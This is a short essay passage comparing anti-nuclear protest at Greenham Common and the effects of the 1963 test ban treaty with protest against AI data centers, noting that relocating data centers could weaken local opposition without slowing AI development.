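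Protest sites also differ between nuclear weapons and AI. The missiles at Greenham Common were part of the danger the women were protesting against, so removing them reduced it, whereas closing one data center may only move its work to another. The 1963 treaty is a closer parallel, because it moved nuclear tests underground, and protest faded while the arms race continued. If AI companies moved their data centers to places with few neighbours, they could similarly lose many of their opponents without slowing down.
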